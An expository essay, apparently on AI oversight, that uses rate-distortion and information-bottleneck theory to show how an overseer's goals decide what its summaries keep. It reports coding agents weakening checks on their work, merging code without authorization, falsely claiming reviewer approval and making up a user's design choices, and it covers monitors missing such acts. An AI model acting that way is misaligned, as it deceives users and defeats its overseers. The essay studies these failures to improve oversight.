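# Do an overseer's goals shape which abstractions of a model's behavior it can perceive?

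## What an overseer sees, and what it must leave out

In AI safety, oversight means watching an AI system and judging its behavior. The overseer can be a person or another AI system, and the system it watches is called the target model. A modern target model produces far more behavior than any overseer can take in, so the overseer works from a summary, which is whatever it retains of what it observed. If two overseers have different questions about the same model and each retains only what is relevant to its own, their summaries may be impossible to combine into one account of the model.

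### One set of sessions, two reports

Coding agents are language models that edit files and run commands on a programmer's behalf. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with these agents. The sessions contain more than 229,000 user requests and 2 million tool calls, which are single actions such as changing a file. A product manager and a safety reviewer might each want a one-page summary of these sessions.

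The manager's page could use figures from Baumann and colleagues. An AI judge rated 87.5% of sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success. Users kept 59.4% of the code the agents wrote. The median cost per 100 lines was $2.71 when an agent wrote nearly all of the code that went into the project, and $0.92 when a person and an agent shared the writing.

The reviewer's example is *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study in which the research organisation Transluce ran AI judges over roughly 5,000 sessions from the same dataset. The judges looked for monitor evasion, where an agent weakens the checks on its work without permission, and overselling, where an agent leads the user to think the work is more complete or better tested than the record supports. They found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. In some of these cases, agents merged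 code into a project's main branch without authorization or falsely claimed approval from a reviewing agent.

An example in Transluce's instructions to its judge shows how little the two pages would share. A user ran a planning procedure in which the agent was supposed to interview the user about design choices, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up the user's choices, wrote them into a file that other agents would treat as settled, and saved it to the project. To the reviewer, this is a severe case of overselling. In the manager's figures, it could appear only as a few discarded lines and perhaps a poor rating.

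One overseer can also have both goals. Baumann and colleagues themselves counted security flaws, and found 0.47 per 1,000 lines where the agent wrote nearly all the code, compared with 0.12 where people wrote it. But space on a page is limited, so adding one figure means leaving out another.

### Why nobody reads it all

The most obvious obstacle is length. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) describe a single run in which an agent had to produce a machine-learning paper. It generated 13 million tokens (word fragments), 89% of them in work it delegated to sub-agents. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describe a "human attention bottleneck" in which reviewers' hours cannot grow as fast as the transcripts. Companies face the same problem on a larger scale. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand,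 a trade news site, OpenAI had an automated monitor check tens of millions of its internal coding runs over five months, and about 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert and went to staff for review.

A person given a transcript may not take it all in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that a supervisor has to keep a mental model of a large and mixed stream of information while trying to get a job done with the agent. AI overseers read faster, but *Classifier context rot* found in tests that language models miss dangerous actions more often when the transcript is longer. An AI judge that does read everything also writes more text, which somebody must then shorten.

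Looking inside the network is no easier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, calls manual inspection impractical at current model sizes. The automated tools that have replaced it extract millions of separate items, again more than anyone will read.

### Abstractions

An overseer shortens a long record by applying an abstraction, which is a rule that treats many different behaviors or internal states as the same. The summary is what the overseer keeps.

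A pass/fail score is about as coarse as abstractions get, and an overseer who sees only the score can't tell how an agent failed. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, note that tests of web-browsing agents give a zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card details while trying. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, make the same point about a coding agent that fails through a syntax error and one that fails by deleting a whole branch of a project.

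Finer rules also lose information, though different information. *Clio* (2024) describes a system for finding patterns in large numbers of AI conversations. It extracts chosen attributes from each conversation, then groups the conversations by one of them, such as topic. Two conversations on the same topic can end up in the same group even if the model behaved well in one and badly in the other. Transluce's rubric reduces a transcript of any length to three yes-or-no marks (whether the behavior occurred, whether the verdict was a close call, and whether the case was severe) and a written justification.

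The overseer's goal shapes the choice of rule. In Transect, a software package for reading long agent runs, the user supplies the categories and a language model sorts the agent's activity into them. Pilditch and colleagues used categories of research activity on their 13-million-token run and found much operational work and manuscript writing but little sustained effort to generate hypotheses. An analyst who had instead supplied categories of rule-breaking would have learned nothing about how much effort went into generating hypotheses.

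Kirgis and colleagues make choosing a goal the first step of any such analysis, because the goal determines which errors the analyst can tolerate. Someone looking for deleted databases can tolerate false alarms, since there will be few and a person can check each one, but missing a deletion is a more serious error. Someone estimating how much an agent's habit affects its success has to worry about both false alarms and misses, because either can bias the estimate. In the next section's mathematics, the distortion measure represents how serious each error is, and the rate is the length of the summary in bits.

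### What there is to look at

The easiest evidence for an overseer to collect is the target model's outputs and the transcripts that record its actions, their results, and often some written reasoning. This evidence quickly covers a wide range of behavior. But Barez and colleagues stress that two models can give identical answers through very different internal processes, one sound and the other a shortcut that fails in new conditions. A model may also recognize that it is being tested and adjust its behavior.

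An overseer can also ask which parts of the input mattered. An attribution method scores how much each piece of the input, such as a pixel in a picture or a word in a prompt, contributed to a prediction. One early technique, the saliency map, works back from the output through the network to calculate how sensitive the prediction is to each pixel, producing a kind of heat map over the image. For a coding agent, such scores might suggest that a stray comment in a file contributed more to a deletion than the user's request did. They would not show what the network did with the comment, and different methods can score the same prediction quite differently.

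Then there is the network's internal activity. At each layer a network turns its input into a long list of numbers, and the pattern by which it encodes an input is its representation. Single entries in the list, the neurons, are hard to read because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features in a second sense of the word: patterns of activity, often directions in the space of all possible activity, that go with a recognisable concept and that change the model's behavior when someone strengthens or weakens them. On the simplest account, the activity h(x) that an input x produces is roughly a weighted sum,

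h(x) ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is a feature's direction and each α is the strength of that feature for this input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to find such a sum. It rewrites the model's activity as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary of features, and the overseer reads the active entries in place of the raw numbers.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers think produces a given behavior. They test this by switching parts off, or by swapping in activity from another input, and checking whether the behavior changes. This work can support claims about how a behavior comes about, which transcripts alone cannot. But it is slow and usually incomplete, and analysts who study the same model can arrive at different dictionaries and circuits.

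### Three claims that are easy to run together

The claim that goals shape what overseers see can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that overseers with different goals keep different distinctions. This can be true and harmless, as when one reviewer records whether each incident was mild or severe and another records only whether there was an incident. The second record can be derived from the first.

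A stronger claim is that their summaries are incomparable, meaning that neither can be worked out from the other. Suppose a manager records whether the user kept the code from each coding session, and a reviewer records whether the agent evaded review. Their summaries are incomparable because knowing either fact about a session leaves the other open. The summaries don't conflict, though, and a list giving both facts for every session would be a joint summary that serves both readers. Separate percentages could not replace that list, because 59.4% and 1.9% don't show whether users kept more or less of the code in the sessions where the agent evaded review.

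The strongest claim is that the summaries contradict each other, so that they cannot both be true. Two descriptions of SWE-chat come close to this. Baumann and colleagues report that SLEIGHT-Bench, a collection of attacks designed to evade monitors, used SWE-chat transcripts as a benign baseline, meaning ordinary traffic for calibrating a monitor. Transluce found severe monitor evasion in about one session in fifty. If "benign" means that no agent misbehaved, one of these descriptions is wrong, at least for the dataset as a whole. Both can be true if it means only that nobody planted an attack. Many apparent contradictions between overseers probably arise because a word can be read in two ways.

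People use "incompatible" loosely for both incomparable and contradictory summaries. The sections below always name the one they mean.

Overseers with the same goal can also contradict each other. Transluce's rubric has a special mark for transcripts that the same judge, following the same instructions, would decide either way about half the time. Pilditch and colleagues list other choices that can change a result even when the question stays the same, including the judge model, the wording of the rubric and the unit of analysis. So a disagreement between a safety reviewer and a product manager is weak evidence about the effect of their goals until someone has checked how often two safety reviewers disagree. A clean test changes only what the overseer is trying to find out, and holds the record, the overseer's ability and the time available constant.

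### Not looking, not perceiving, not reporting

A fact can go missing from a summary at three points, and the finished summary will look the same in each case.

An overseer may miss a problem because it never looked for it. Kirgis and colleagues examined a widely used test of airline customer-service agents and found that 25 of its 50 tasks had faults that no one could have detected from the scores alone, such as ambiguous instructions or a reference answer that broke the airline's own policy. Removing those tasks raised the average score of the 13 models they studied from 20.8% to 40.0%.

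An overseer may also have the evidence in view and fail to perceive it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. With a wordy step-by-step display, participants missed small errors that had large effects. A redesigned display helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

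In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) show how an overseer can fail to perceive a change because it did not look in the right place. They altered software so that it no longer did what its documentation described, for example by replacing an exact-match scoring rule with one that accepts similar meanings, and kept only the alterations that the software's existing tests did not catch. An overseer who relies on those tests will miss the alterations. The eight language models used as monitors had access to both the code and the documentation, but none came close to a perfect score. Sun and colleagues also draw on the study of human operators, who must notice what happened, understand its significance and anticipate what may follow. An overseer may notice that an agent dropped incomplete records from a dataset but not understand that the analysis now describes a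 different population.

Finally, the overseer may have perceived something and left it out of its report. Transluce's judge marked both mild and severe cases, but the headline rates cover only the severe ones. Asking the overseer directly can reveal such omissions. If it can answer a question about something missing from its report, it had perceived it. Much of the evidence on AI overseers consists of written reports, and without such a follow-up question, readers cannot tell from a report which of the three failures occurred.

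### The case that goals matter less than this suggests

The distinctions an overseer draws might come from the target model instead of from the overseer. One equation and the starting conditions can reproduce a long table of a pendulum's positions over time. Anyone who wants a short and accurate description of the pendulum's motion has good reason to arrive at that equation, whatever their purpose.

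Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the pendulum to illustrate what they mean by structure and argue that neural networks have it too. A network that performs well on unseen data must have picked up regularities, and its internal computations then amount to an explanation of its own behavior. They call the ideal version of this explanation the "ur-explanation" and argue that each model has only one. An analyst's account is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps, and not only its predicted outputs, match the network's. If they are right, competent overseers who study the internals are all working toward the same explanation, and their goals affect mainly where they start.

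This is a serious position, and some of the theory below supports it, notably the work on natural latents, which are variables that account for all the dependence between the parts of a system and that an observer can recover from each part alone. Its defenders concede some of its limits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present it as a conjecture that people can understand what networks have learned, and they allow that some models may rely on memorised answers or a collection of faulty rules of thumb. Some of what overseers want to know is also not in the network. The manager's cost per 100 lines, for example, depends on prices and users' habits. And a single true explanation could still be far too long for one page, so two overseers who both had it could choose different parts to cut. Much therefore depends on whether the structure inside a target model is compact enough to fit in a short summary,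 whatever its purpose.

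## How a goal decides what a limited summary keeps

Rate-distortion theory is the mathematics of how short a summary can be when its reader will accept some errors. Claude Shannon sketched it in 1948 and developed it more rigorously in 1959, with signals such as speech and music in mind. An overseer with one page to cover 18,000 coding sessions has a similar problem, and the theory shows exactly where the overseer's goal affects the summary.

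### Rate, distortion and the shortest summary

Let X be what the overseer summarizes, here one episode of an agent's work, and let p(x) be the probability of each possible episode x. The overseer writes a summary Z by following a rule p(z|x), which gives the probability of writing z after observing x. The abstraction is this rule. It may be deterministic, like a rubric that puts each episode in one category, or partly random, like an AI judge that can return different verdicts on the same episode.

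The entropy of X measures, in bits, how uncertain the overseer is about the episode beforehand:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

It is 1 bit for a fair coin, 2 bits for four equally likely outcomes and 0 for a certainty. The conditional entropy H(X|Z) is the average uncertainty that remains for somebody who has read the summary. The difference between the two is the mutual information,

I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z),

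and this is the rate, the number of bits the summary carries about the episode. It runs from 0, when the summary has nothing to do with the episode, up to H(X), when a reader can recover the episode exactly.

A low rate is easy to achieve, since a blank page has a rate of zero. What rules out the blank page is the distortion measure d(x,z), a number (zero or more) for how costly it is to have z on the page when x is what happened. The rate-distortion function is then

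R(D) = the minimum of I(X;Z) over all rules p(z|x) for which the average of d(X,Z) is at most D.

Shannon proved that no method can hold the average distortion to D with fewer than R(D) bits per episode, and that some methods come as close to R(D) as one likes if they encode many independent episodes together (Gündüz, Qin and colleagues, 2022, *Beyond Transmitting Bits*). An overseer with a fixed page length wants to know the least distortion possible for a given number of bits. The inverse function, D(R), gives this minimum, and Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022) use it in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* to describe decision makers with limited capacity. D(R) is convex, so the first bits of a good summary reduce distortion more than the later ones do.

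### The goal is an input

These definitions don't specify d, so the designer has to choose it. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) calls this the main problem with the theory, because the distortion function determines which features are relevant, yet its choice "is not part of the theory". *A Linear Programming Approach for Resource-Aware Information-Theoretic Tree Abstractions* (Larsson, Maity and Tsiotras, 2022), a paper on simplified maps for robots, adds that the theory offers no guidance on how to construct a distortion function. Shannon recognized this in 1948, when he suggested that the structure of the ear and brain implicitly determines how to judge a reproduction of speech, and that one suitable measure would be the share of words a listener gets wrong.

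A transcript of recorded speech has far lower entropy than the sound wave, so it is an excellent summary for somebody who wants the words, but it is a poor one for somebody who wants to identify the speaker. The recording and the laws of compression are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the goal.

The formula for the best rule shows how the choice of d takes effect. For a given set of possible summaries, the rule that reaches the minimum has the form

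p(z|x) = p(z) · e^(−β d(x,z)) / N(x),

where N(x) scales the probabilities so that they add up to one, and β is a number that sets how heavily errors count against bits. Summaries with low distortion for an episode get high probability. The episode's content affects the choice only through d. If two episodes have the same distortion for every possible summary, the formula gives them identical probabilities, and no reader of the summary can tell which of the two occurred. The overseer has merged them, and has done so because its goal assigns no cost to confusing them.

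The best summary depends on how much each mistake matters, as well as on which distinctions matter. Transluce found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of coding sessions. Suppose an overseer must write the same verdict for every session, which is a summary with a rate of zero. If a miss and a false alarm each carry a loss of 1, the best verdict is "no evasion", with an average loss of 0.019 per session. If a miss carries a loss of 100 and a false alarm still carries a loss of 1, "no evasion" has an average loss of 1.9 and "evasion" only 0.98, so "evasion" becomes the best verdict. Two overseers who care about the same fact and have the same evidence could therefore write opposite verdicts because they weigh mistakes differently. A reader who took the verdicts as factual claims would think they contradicted each other.

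### When the overseer wants something it cannot see

Overseers seldom want the transcript for its own sake. They want to know something that the transcript is evidence for, such as whether the agent misled its user. Call this hidden feature Y. Information theorists know the problem as remote rate-distortion, and Gündüz and colleagues trace it to work by Dobrushin and Tsybakov, who showed that it reduces to the ordinary problem with a modified distortion measure. In its simplest form, where the summary z is a verdict about y, the modified measure is

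d̂(x,z) = Σ p(y|x) d(y,z), summed over the possible values of y.

This is the loss the overseer should expect from verdict z, given the evidence about Y in transcript x. Suppose one transcript leaves a 30% chance that the agent misled the user, and that any wrong verdict has a loss of 1. Writing "honest" then has an expected loss of 0.3, and writing "misled" has an expected loss of 0.7. A transcript from an unrelated project, in another programming language, that also leaves a 30% chance has the same expected losses. By the argument above, the best summary merges the two transcripts and drops the differences between them, because none of those differences bears on the judgment.

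Overseers can also differ in the probabilities p(y|x) they use in this formula. Two safety reviewers may agree on what matters and how bad each mistake is, but one may think an unexplained change to a test file makes deception likely while the other thinks it is ordinary tidying. Their modified distortion measures then differ, and their summaries may differ too, even though they have the same goal.

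Sometimes nobody can write down a sensible table of costs. Tishby and colleagues proposed the information bottleneck for this situation. The overseer names a relevant variable Y and supplies the joint probabilities of X and Y. The method then looks for the summary that minimizes

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y).

The first term is the rate, and the second rewards information about Y in the summary. At β = 0, only the rate matters, so all episodes go into the same category. As β grows, the summary distinguishes finer differences between episodes.

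Although the overseer supplies no distortion measure, one comes out of the mathematics. The solution has the same exponential form as before, with d(x,z) replaced by the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

Σ p(y|x) log [ p(y|x) / p(y|z) ], summed over y.

This measures how far the overseer's beliefs about Y, after seeing only the summary, differ from those the full transcript would support. It is zero when the two match, so merging two transcripts that each indicate a 90% chance of deception loses no information about Y. Merging one of them with an equally common transcript that indicates a 10% chance leaves the overseer at 50% for both and loses about half a bit for each. Gündüz and colleagues show that the information bottleneck is remote rate-distortion with a particular penalty. The overseer reports a probability for each value of Y, and the penalty is larger the less probability it gave to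 the true value.

*The deterministic information bottleneck* (Strouse and Schwab, 2016) replaces the rate I(X;Z) with H(Z), the entropy of the summary itself. This variant suits rubrics better because it favors rules that assign each case to one category. It also penalizes spreading cases across many categories.

All of these methods still need a goal as an input. With the information bottleneck, the overseer doesn't have to specify how bad each error is, but somebody still has to choose Y, the variable the summary should preserve information about.

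### Two overseers, one bit

The smallest example with two goals has two facts per episode. S records whether the agent did something unsafe, and Q records whether it finished the task. Each is true with probability 1/2. A report on an episode holds one bit. The safety overseer loses 1 point for a wrong belief about S and nothing for a wrong belief about Q, and the reverse is true for the product overseer. They see the same episodes, are equally able, and know the probabilities below.

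| Episode | S and Q independent | S and Q agree 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, finished | 25% | 45% |
| Unsafe, not finished | 25% | 5% |
| Safe, finished | 25% | 5% |
| Safe, not finished | 25% | 45% |

A one-bit report has only two values, so for the safety overseer to recover S without error, one value must mark every unsafe episode and the other every safe one. The report then can't make any other distinction between episodes. Apart from swapping the two labels, S is therefore the only one-bit report that serves this overseer perfectly, and Q is the only one that serves the other. Each choice follows from the overseer's goal and isn't an arbitrary one that discussion might reverse.

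Suppose first that S and Q are independent. Learning S leaves the uncertainty about Q at a full bit, so

I(S;Q) = H(Q) − H(Q|S) = 1 − 1 = 0.

The two reports share 0 bits of information. If the product overseer receives the safety report, it can only guess whether the agent finished, and it will be wrong half the time, just as it would be with no report. The same is true if the safety overseer receives the product report.

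In the right-hand column the agent mostly finishes when it breaks the rules and fails when it keeps to them. To work out what the reports now have in common, one needs the binary entropy function, which gives the uncertainty of a yes-or-no fact that has probability p:

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

(This h has no connection with the h(x) that stood for a network's activity in the previous section.) It is 0 when p is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5. For a fact that is true one time in ten,

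h(0.1) = 0.1 × 3.322 + 0.9 × 0.152 = 0.469.

Somebody who knows S can predict Q with 90% accuracy, so the uncertainty left about Q is h(0.1). The reports share

I(S;Q) = 1 − h(0.1) = 0.531 bits,

and an overseer who receives the other's report and makes the best guess is wrong 10% of the time. If the agent instead finished mostly when it behaved safely, the numbers would be the same, because the reader would simply guess the other way.

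In both cases the reports are incomparable, but they never contradict each other. The correlation changes only how much an overseer loses by reading the wrong report. That loss can be small on average and still fall on the episodes that matter most. Here the errors are exactly the episodes that don't fit the pattern. Five percent of all episodes are unsafe and unfinished, and a safety overseer who relies on the product report will mark all of them safe.

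The product report is also inefficient for a safety overseer. For a fair bit with errors counted this way, R(D) = 1 − h(D) when D is between 0 and 0.5. An overseer willing to accept 10% errors would need only 0.531 bits per episode, averaged over many episodes. The product report uses a full bit to give the same accuracy, 0.469 bits more than necessary. The overseer's guess also depends on knowing the 90% figure and on that figure staying the same. If the next version of the agent finished mostly by behaving safely, an overseer who kept guessing the old way would be wrong 90% of the time.

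### The same merging in agents that learn tasks

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward, has its own version of this problem. The agent's situation at any moment is its state, and most tasks have far more states than the agent needs to distinguish. A state abstraction treats several of them as one. In *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Abel (2020) gives the example of an agent walking down a wide, empty hallway to an exit. Two coordinates give its position, but the sideways one doesn't affect how it should act or how well it will do. An abstraction that keeps only the distance along the hall reduces a grid of N × M states to M. If the task were to press a switch on the left-hand wall, the agent would need the sideways coordinate, so this abstraction would not work.

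"Makes no difference for the task" can have several meanings, and Abel reviews a scheme by Li, Walsh and Littman that orders five of them from strictest to loosest. The first merges two states only if every action brings the same reward in both and leads to the same merged states with the same probabilities. The second requires each action to have the same long-run value in both states, whatever policy (rule for choosing actions) the agent follows afterwards. The third compares those values only for the best policy. The fourth requires the same best action with the same value. The fifth merges any two states that have the same best action. The first four always allow the agent to recover the best policy for the original problem, but the fifth does not. An overseer that keeps only pass or fail verdicts applies something like the fifth test, so nobody can use its records to decide which failing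 agent to shut down first.

Abel also explicitly framed the problem as compression. A demonstrator already knew how to act in Four Rooms, an 11-by-11 grid divided by walls into four connected rooms, with a reward in the top right corner. The algorithm, based on the deterministic information bottleneck, grouped the grid's cells so as to use few groups while still predicting the demonstrator's action, which was the relevant variable Y. A higher β put less pressure on the algorithm to compress. At β = 0 it put the entire grid into one group, and the resulting policy did much worse than the demonstrator's. At β = 1 it found four groups, roughly one for each best action, and the policy was almost as good as the demonstrator's. At β = 20 it found many more groups, with no real gain in performance. The groups follow the task rather than the layout of the rooms. If the reward were in another corner,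 the best action would change in many cells, and the grouping would have to change too.

A grouping that helps with one task can hinder further learning. Abel gave several of these groupings to a standard learning algorithm. After 100 episodes, the learner with the β = 1 grouping was ahead. After 1,000, the learner with the full grid had overtaken every learner with a grouping, because it could still find distinctions that the groupings had removed.

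Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, addresses this by letting the resolution change during learning. The method merges combinations of a state and an action, and its distortion measure counts two combinations as close if they bring similar rewards and lead to similar futures. Rosas proves that the error in the agent's estimate of how well it can do is at most

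(learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ),

where γ, a number below 1, is the weight the agent gives to future rewards. Learning error is what further practice at the current resolution could remove, and abstraction error is what the merging itself introduces. The agent starts with a coarse abstraction and moves to a finer one when the learning error has fallen to the size of the abstraction error, since practice at the old resolution has little left to offer.

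Rosas measured how much the abstraction retained at the first point where the agent performed optimally. In Four Rooms, it kept the equivalent of 31.8% of all state-action combinations, and most of the reduction came from merging states. In Taxi, where an agent collects and delivers a passenger, it kept 15.9%. Most of that reduction came from merging actions, because picking up and dropping off matter only in a few situations. In DoorKey, where the agent must fetch a key before it can open a door, it kept 13.3% and merged both states and actions heavily. Exact methods, which preserve the full value of every choice, had to keep 95.2%, 33.3% and 20.1% in the same three tasks, even in their more compact version.

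These results support the claim that a task needs only part of the information in its environment, and that which part it needs depends on the task. They are weaker evidence about goals alone, because each of the three tasks takes place in a different world. The problems are also small enough to list every state in a table, which nobody can do for a coding agent's transcripts. A later section describes experiments on whether people simplify in the same way when they plan.

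### Where real overseers fall short of the optimum

R(D) describes the best summary anyone could write. Claypoole, Gong and colleagues (2025) observe in *Document Understanding, Measurement, and Manipulation Using Category Theory* that practical compression schemes do not reach it. They propose plotting a summarizer's own curve by varying the length of its summaries and counting the questions each length leaves unanswered. Gong, Sur and colleagues (2026) did this for current language models in *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization*. One model broke passages of about 5,000 tokens into questions at several levels of detail. The models under test wrote summaries at increasing lengths, and another model tried to answer the questions from the summaries alone.

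Some of the measured curves rose in places, meaning that a longer summary led to more wrong answers, which would not happen on an ideal curve. Gong and colleagues suggest that the longer summaries may have contained inconsistencies or invented details that confused the model answering the questions. In their example, two smaller models did about as well as larger ones below 300 words but made little use of additional space beyond 500. An omission in an AI overseer's report may therefore come from poor use of the available space rather than from its goal.

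Gong and colleagues' measure also has a goal built into it. At each level of detail, every question counts equally, and the rate is the number of words needed to state the answers. The ideal summary that answers k questions therefore contains the k shortest facts, however important the longer ones are. They acknowledge that the weights across levels depend on the task. A safety reviewer who used equal weights would be asking for whichever facts take the fewest words to state.

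Summarizers given the same goal also differ in how much information they convey. In *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, He, Narayan and colleagues (2025) studied systems in which one language model condenses a long document to help another answer a particular question. They estimated the mutual information between document and summary by comparing how probable a summary was given its own document with how probable it was, on average, given the documents in the sample. A model with 7 billion parameters conveyed 5.5 times as many bits per token as a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family, although both were given the same questions. Of the failures in the condensing step, 36.3% were summaries with a wrong answer, 33.3% contained no answer, and 30.4% left out details that the answer required.

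Two identical overseers with the same goals may still arrive at different summaries. The usual algorithm for the information bottleneck improves a starting guess step by step until no small change helps, and Abel notes that this guarantees only a local optimum. Two runs from different starting points can therefore settle on different categories. There is no known efficient way to find the best solution overall, and a closely related problem is NP-hard, which means an efficient general method probably doesn't exist.

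The effect of the goal also depends on space being limited. If the report in the two-bit example could hold two bits, it could record both S and Q, and each overseer could use it without error no matter who wrote it. (The next section covers what is lost when a shorter report has to serve both.) But extra space doesn't guarantee that Q gets recorded. R(D) is a minimum, so the shortest error-free summary for the safety overseer is still S, even when there is room for Q. That overseer's distortion measure gives it no reason to record Q, so it would need another reason, such as expecting that someone will later ask a question it doesn't have today.

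## When two overseers' summaries can be combined

If neither overseer has a reason to record what the other needs, anyone who wants both kinds of information has to combine two reports. When both overseers sort episodes by fixed rules, their reports can always be combined, and correct reports never contradict each other. Reports from inconsistent judges are harder to compare. A single report that serves two goals usually needs extra bits.

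### Summaries as partitions

A deterministic rule divides the possible episodes into groups, one for each entry. Mathematicians call this division a partition and its groups cells. In the two-bit example, the safety report S (unsafe or safe) and the product report Q (finished or not) are different partitions with two cells each.

One partition refines another if each of its cells lies entirely inside a cell of the other. For example, a record that separates mild from severe incidents refines a record of only whether there was an incident. Two deterministic summaries are incomparable when neither one's partition refines the other's, as with S and Q.

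Any two partitions have a common refinement, whose cells are the nonempty overlaps between a cell A of the first partition and a cell B of the second. Every episode lies in exactly one A and exactly one B, so it lies in exactly one overlap, and the overlaps form a partition. Each overlap lies inside an A and inside a B, so this partition refines both. It is the coarsest one that does, because any cell that fits inside both A and B must fit inside their overlap. For S and Q, the common refinement has four cells, which are the four rows of the earlier table. Two deterministic summaries therefore always have a joint summary, which the overseers can produce by writing their entries side by side.

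Keeping only what the two reports have in common is much less useful. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) describes two perception systems that watch the same road junction with different sets of labels. One labels a vehicle "car" where the other distinguishes sedans from SUVs. The finest labels that can be worked out from either system's output alone are "light vehicle", "heavy vehicle" and "person". For S and Q, all four combinations occur, so the same procedure leaves a single label, "episode", which doesn't distinguish any episode from another. This is true even when S and Q agree 90% of the time.

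### Why correct summaries cannot contradict each other

In *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022), a set of lecture notes, a person learns which cell a case belongs to and knows a claim if it holds for every case in that cell. The real case is always in that cell, so nobody can know something false in this sense.

Two correct summaries of the same episode can't contradict each other. If one overseer correctly places the episode in cell A and the other correctly places it in cell B, the episode lies in both cells. The summaries could contradict each other only if A and B had no episode in common. The same is true of summaries of a whole dataset, because the reasoning applies to each episode in it.

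Two overseers can have correct summaries, reason correctly from them, and assign different probabilities to the same claim. In one of Liang's examples, there are four equally likely states, and a claim is true only in states 1 and 4. One person learns that the state is 1 or 2 and gives the claim a probability of 1/2. Another learns that it is 1, 2 or 3 and gives it 1/3.

Another of the examples has the same structure as S and Q when they are independent. Suppose somebody asks whether the agent either broke the rules and finished or kept to them and failed. The safety overseer knows only S and answers 1/2. The product overseer knows only Q and also answers 1/2. They learn nothing by exchanging these probabilities, however often they do it, but if they exchange their entries, they know the answer with certainty. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people who start from the same probabilities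 must agree once their current ones are common knowledge (each knows the other's, knows that the other knows, and so on). The two overseers do agree, but neither knows the answer that their records together would give them, so combining overseers' verdicts is a poor substitute for combining their records.

### How contradictions arise

The argument depends on both overseers classifying correctly, describing the same observed episodes, and claiming no more than their cells support. Contradictions arise when one of these assumptions fails.

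The simplest cause of conflict between two summaries is error. If one overseer records that the agent asked for approval before merging its code and another records that it didn't, and they mean the same thing by "approval", at least one of them is wrong.

Contradictions also arise when overseers extend their summaries to cases they haven't seen. Suppose that in a hundred observed episodes, the tests failed in exactly those where no reviewer was on duty, and the agent edited the tests in those episodes and no others. One overseer reports that the agent edits tests when they fail, and another that it edits them when no reviewer is on duty. Both are right about the hundred episodes, but they make opposite predictions about an episode in which the tests fail while a reviewer is on duty.

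Claims about causes go beyond the observed cases in a similar way. To say that a stray comment caused a deletion is to say something about what the agent would have done without the comment, and nobody has observed that unless they rerun the episode. (A later section covers analysts who make contradictory claims about circuits.)

A difference in goals can contribute to these contradictions, though it doesn't produce any of them by itself. An overseer can only generalize from distinctions it has recorded. A product overseer that records test results but not reviewers would arrive at the first rule and could never arrive at the second. Incomparable records can therefore lead to contradictory predictions, which the overseers could test by running the new case.

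### Ranking noisy summaries

An inconsistent AI judge produces noisy summaries, in which the true state determines only the probability of each entry, so refinement no longer applies directly. The statistician David Blackwell found a replacement in the early 1950s. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) explains it in terms of decision problems. In a decision problem, a reader chooses an action and receives a utility that depends on the action and the true state. One summary is at least as informative as another if, in every decision problem, a reader who makes the best use of it can expect at least as much utility as from the other.

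Nobody could check every decision problem, but Blackwell's theorem makes this unnecessary. It shows that summary 2 is at least as informative as summary 1 exactly when someone could produce summary 1 from summary 2 by adding noise, without looking at the episode again. If the matrices κ₁ and κ₂ hold the two sets of probabilities, the condition is

κ₁ = λκ₂

for some matrix of probabilities λ, which describes the added noise. One half of the theorem is easy to see. A reader with summary 2 can add the noise, then act as a reader of summary 1 would, and so can't do worse. The other half is harder to prove. It states that if no added noise turns summary 2 into summary 1, then summary 1 is better in at least one decision problem. For deterministic summaries, the condition amounts to refinement.

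Many pairs fail the test in both directions. Rauh and colleagues give an example that one can read as a choice between two judges, when half of all episodes are unsafe. A lenient judge flags 90% of unsafe episodes and no safe ones. A strict judge flags every unsafe episode and also 10% of the safe ones. Suppose the right action is worth 2 points in an unsafe episode and 1 point in a safe one. The expected scores are

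lenient: ½ × 0.9 × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.40

strict: ½ × 2 + ½ × 0.9 × 1 = 1.45

If the right action is instead worth 1 point in an unsafe episode and 2 in a safe one, the scores are reversed and the lenient judge is better. Both judges convey 0.76 bits about whether the episode was unsafe, so the rate doesn't determine which judge is better. Two overseers who want to know the same fact can be right to prefer different judges if they value the two kinds of correct decision differently.

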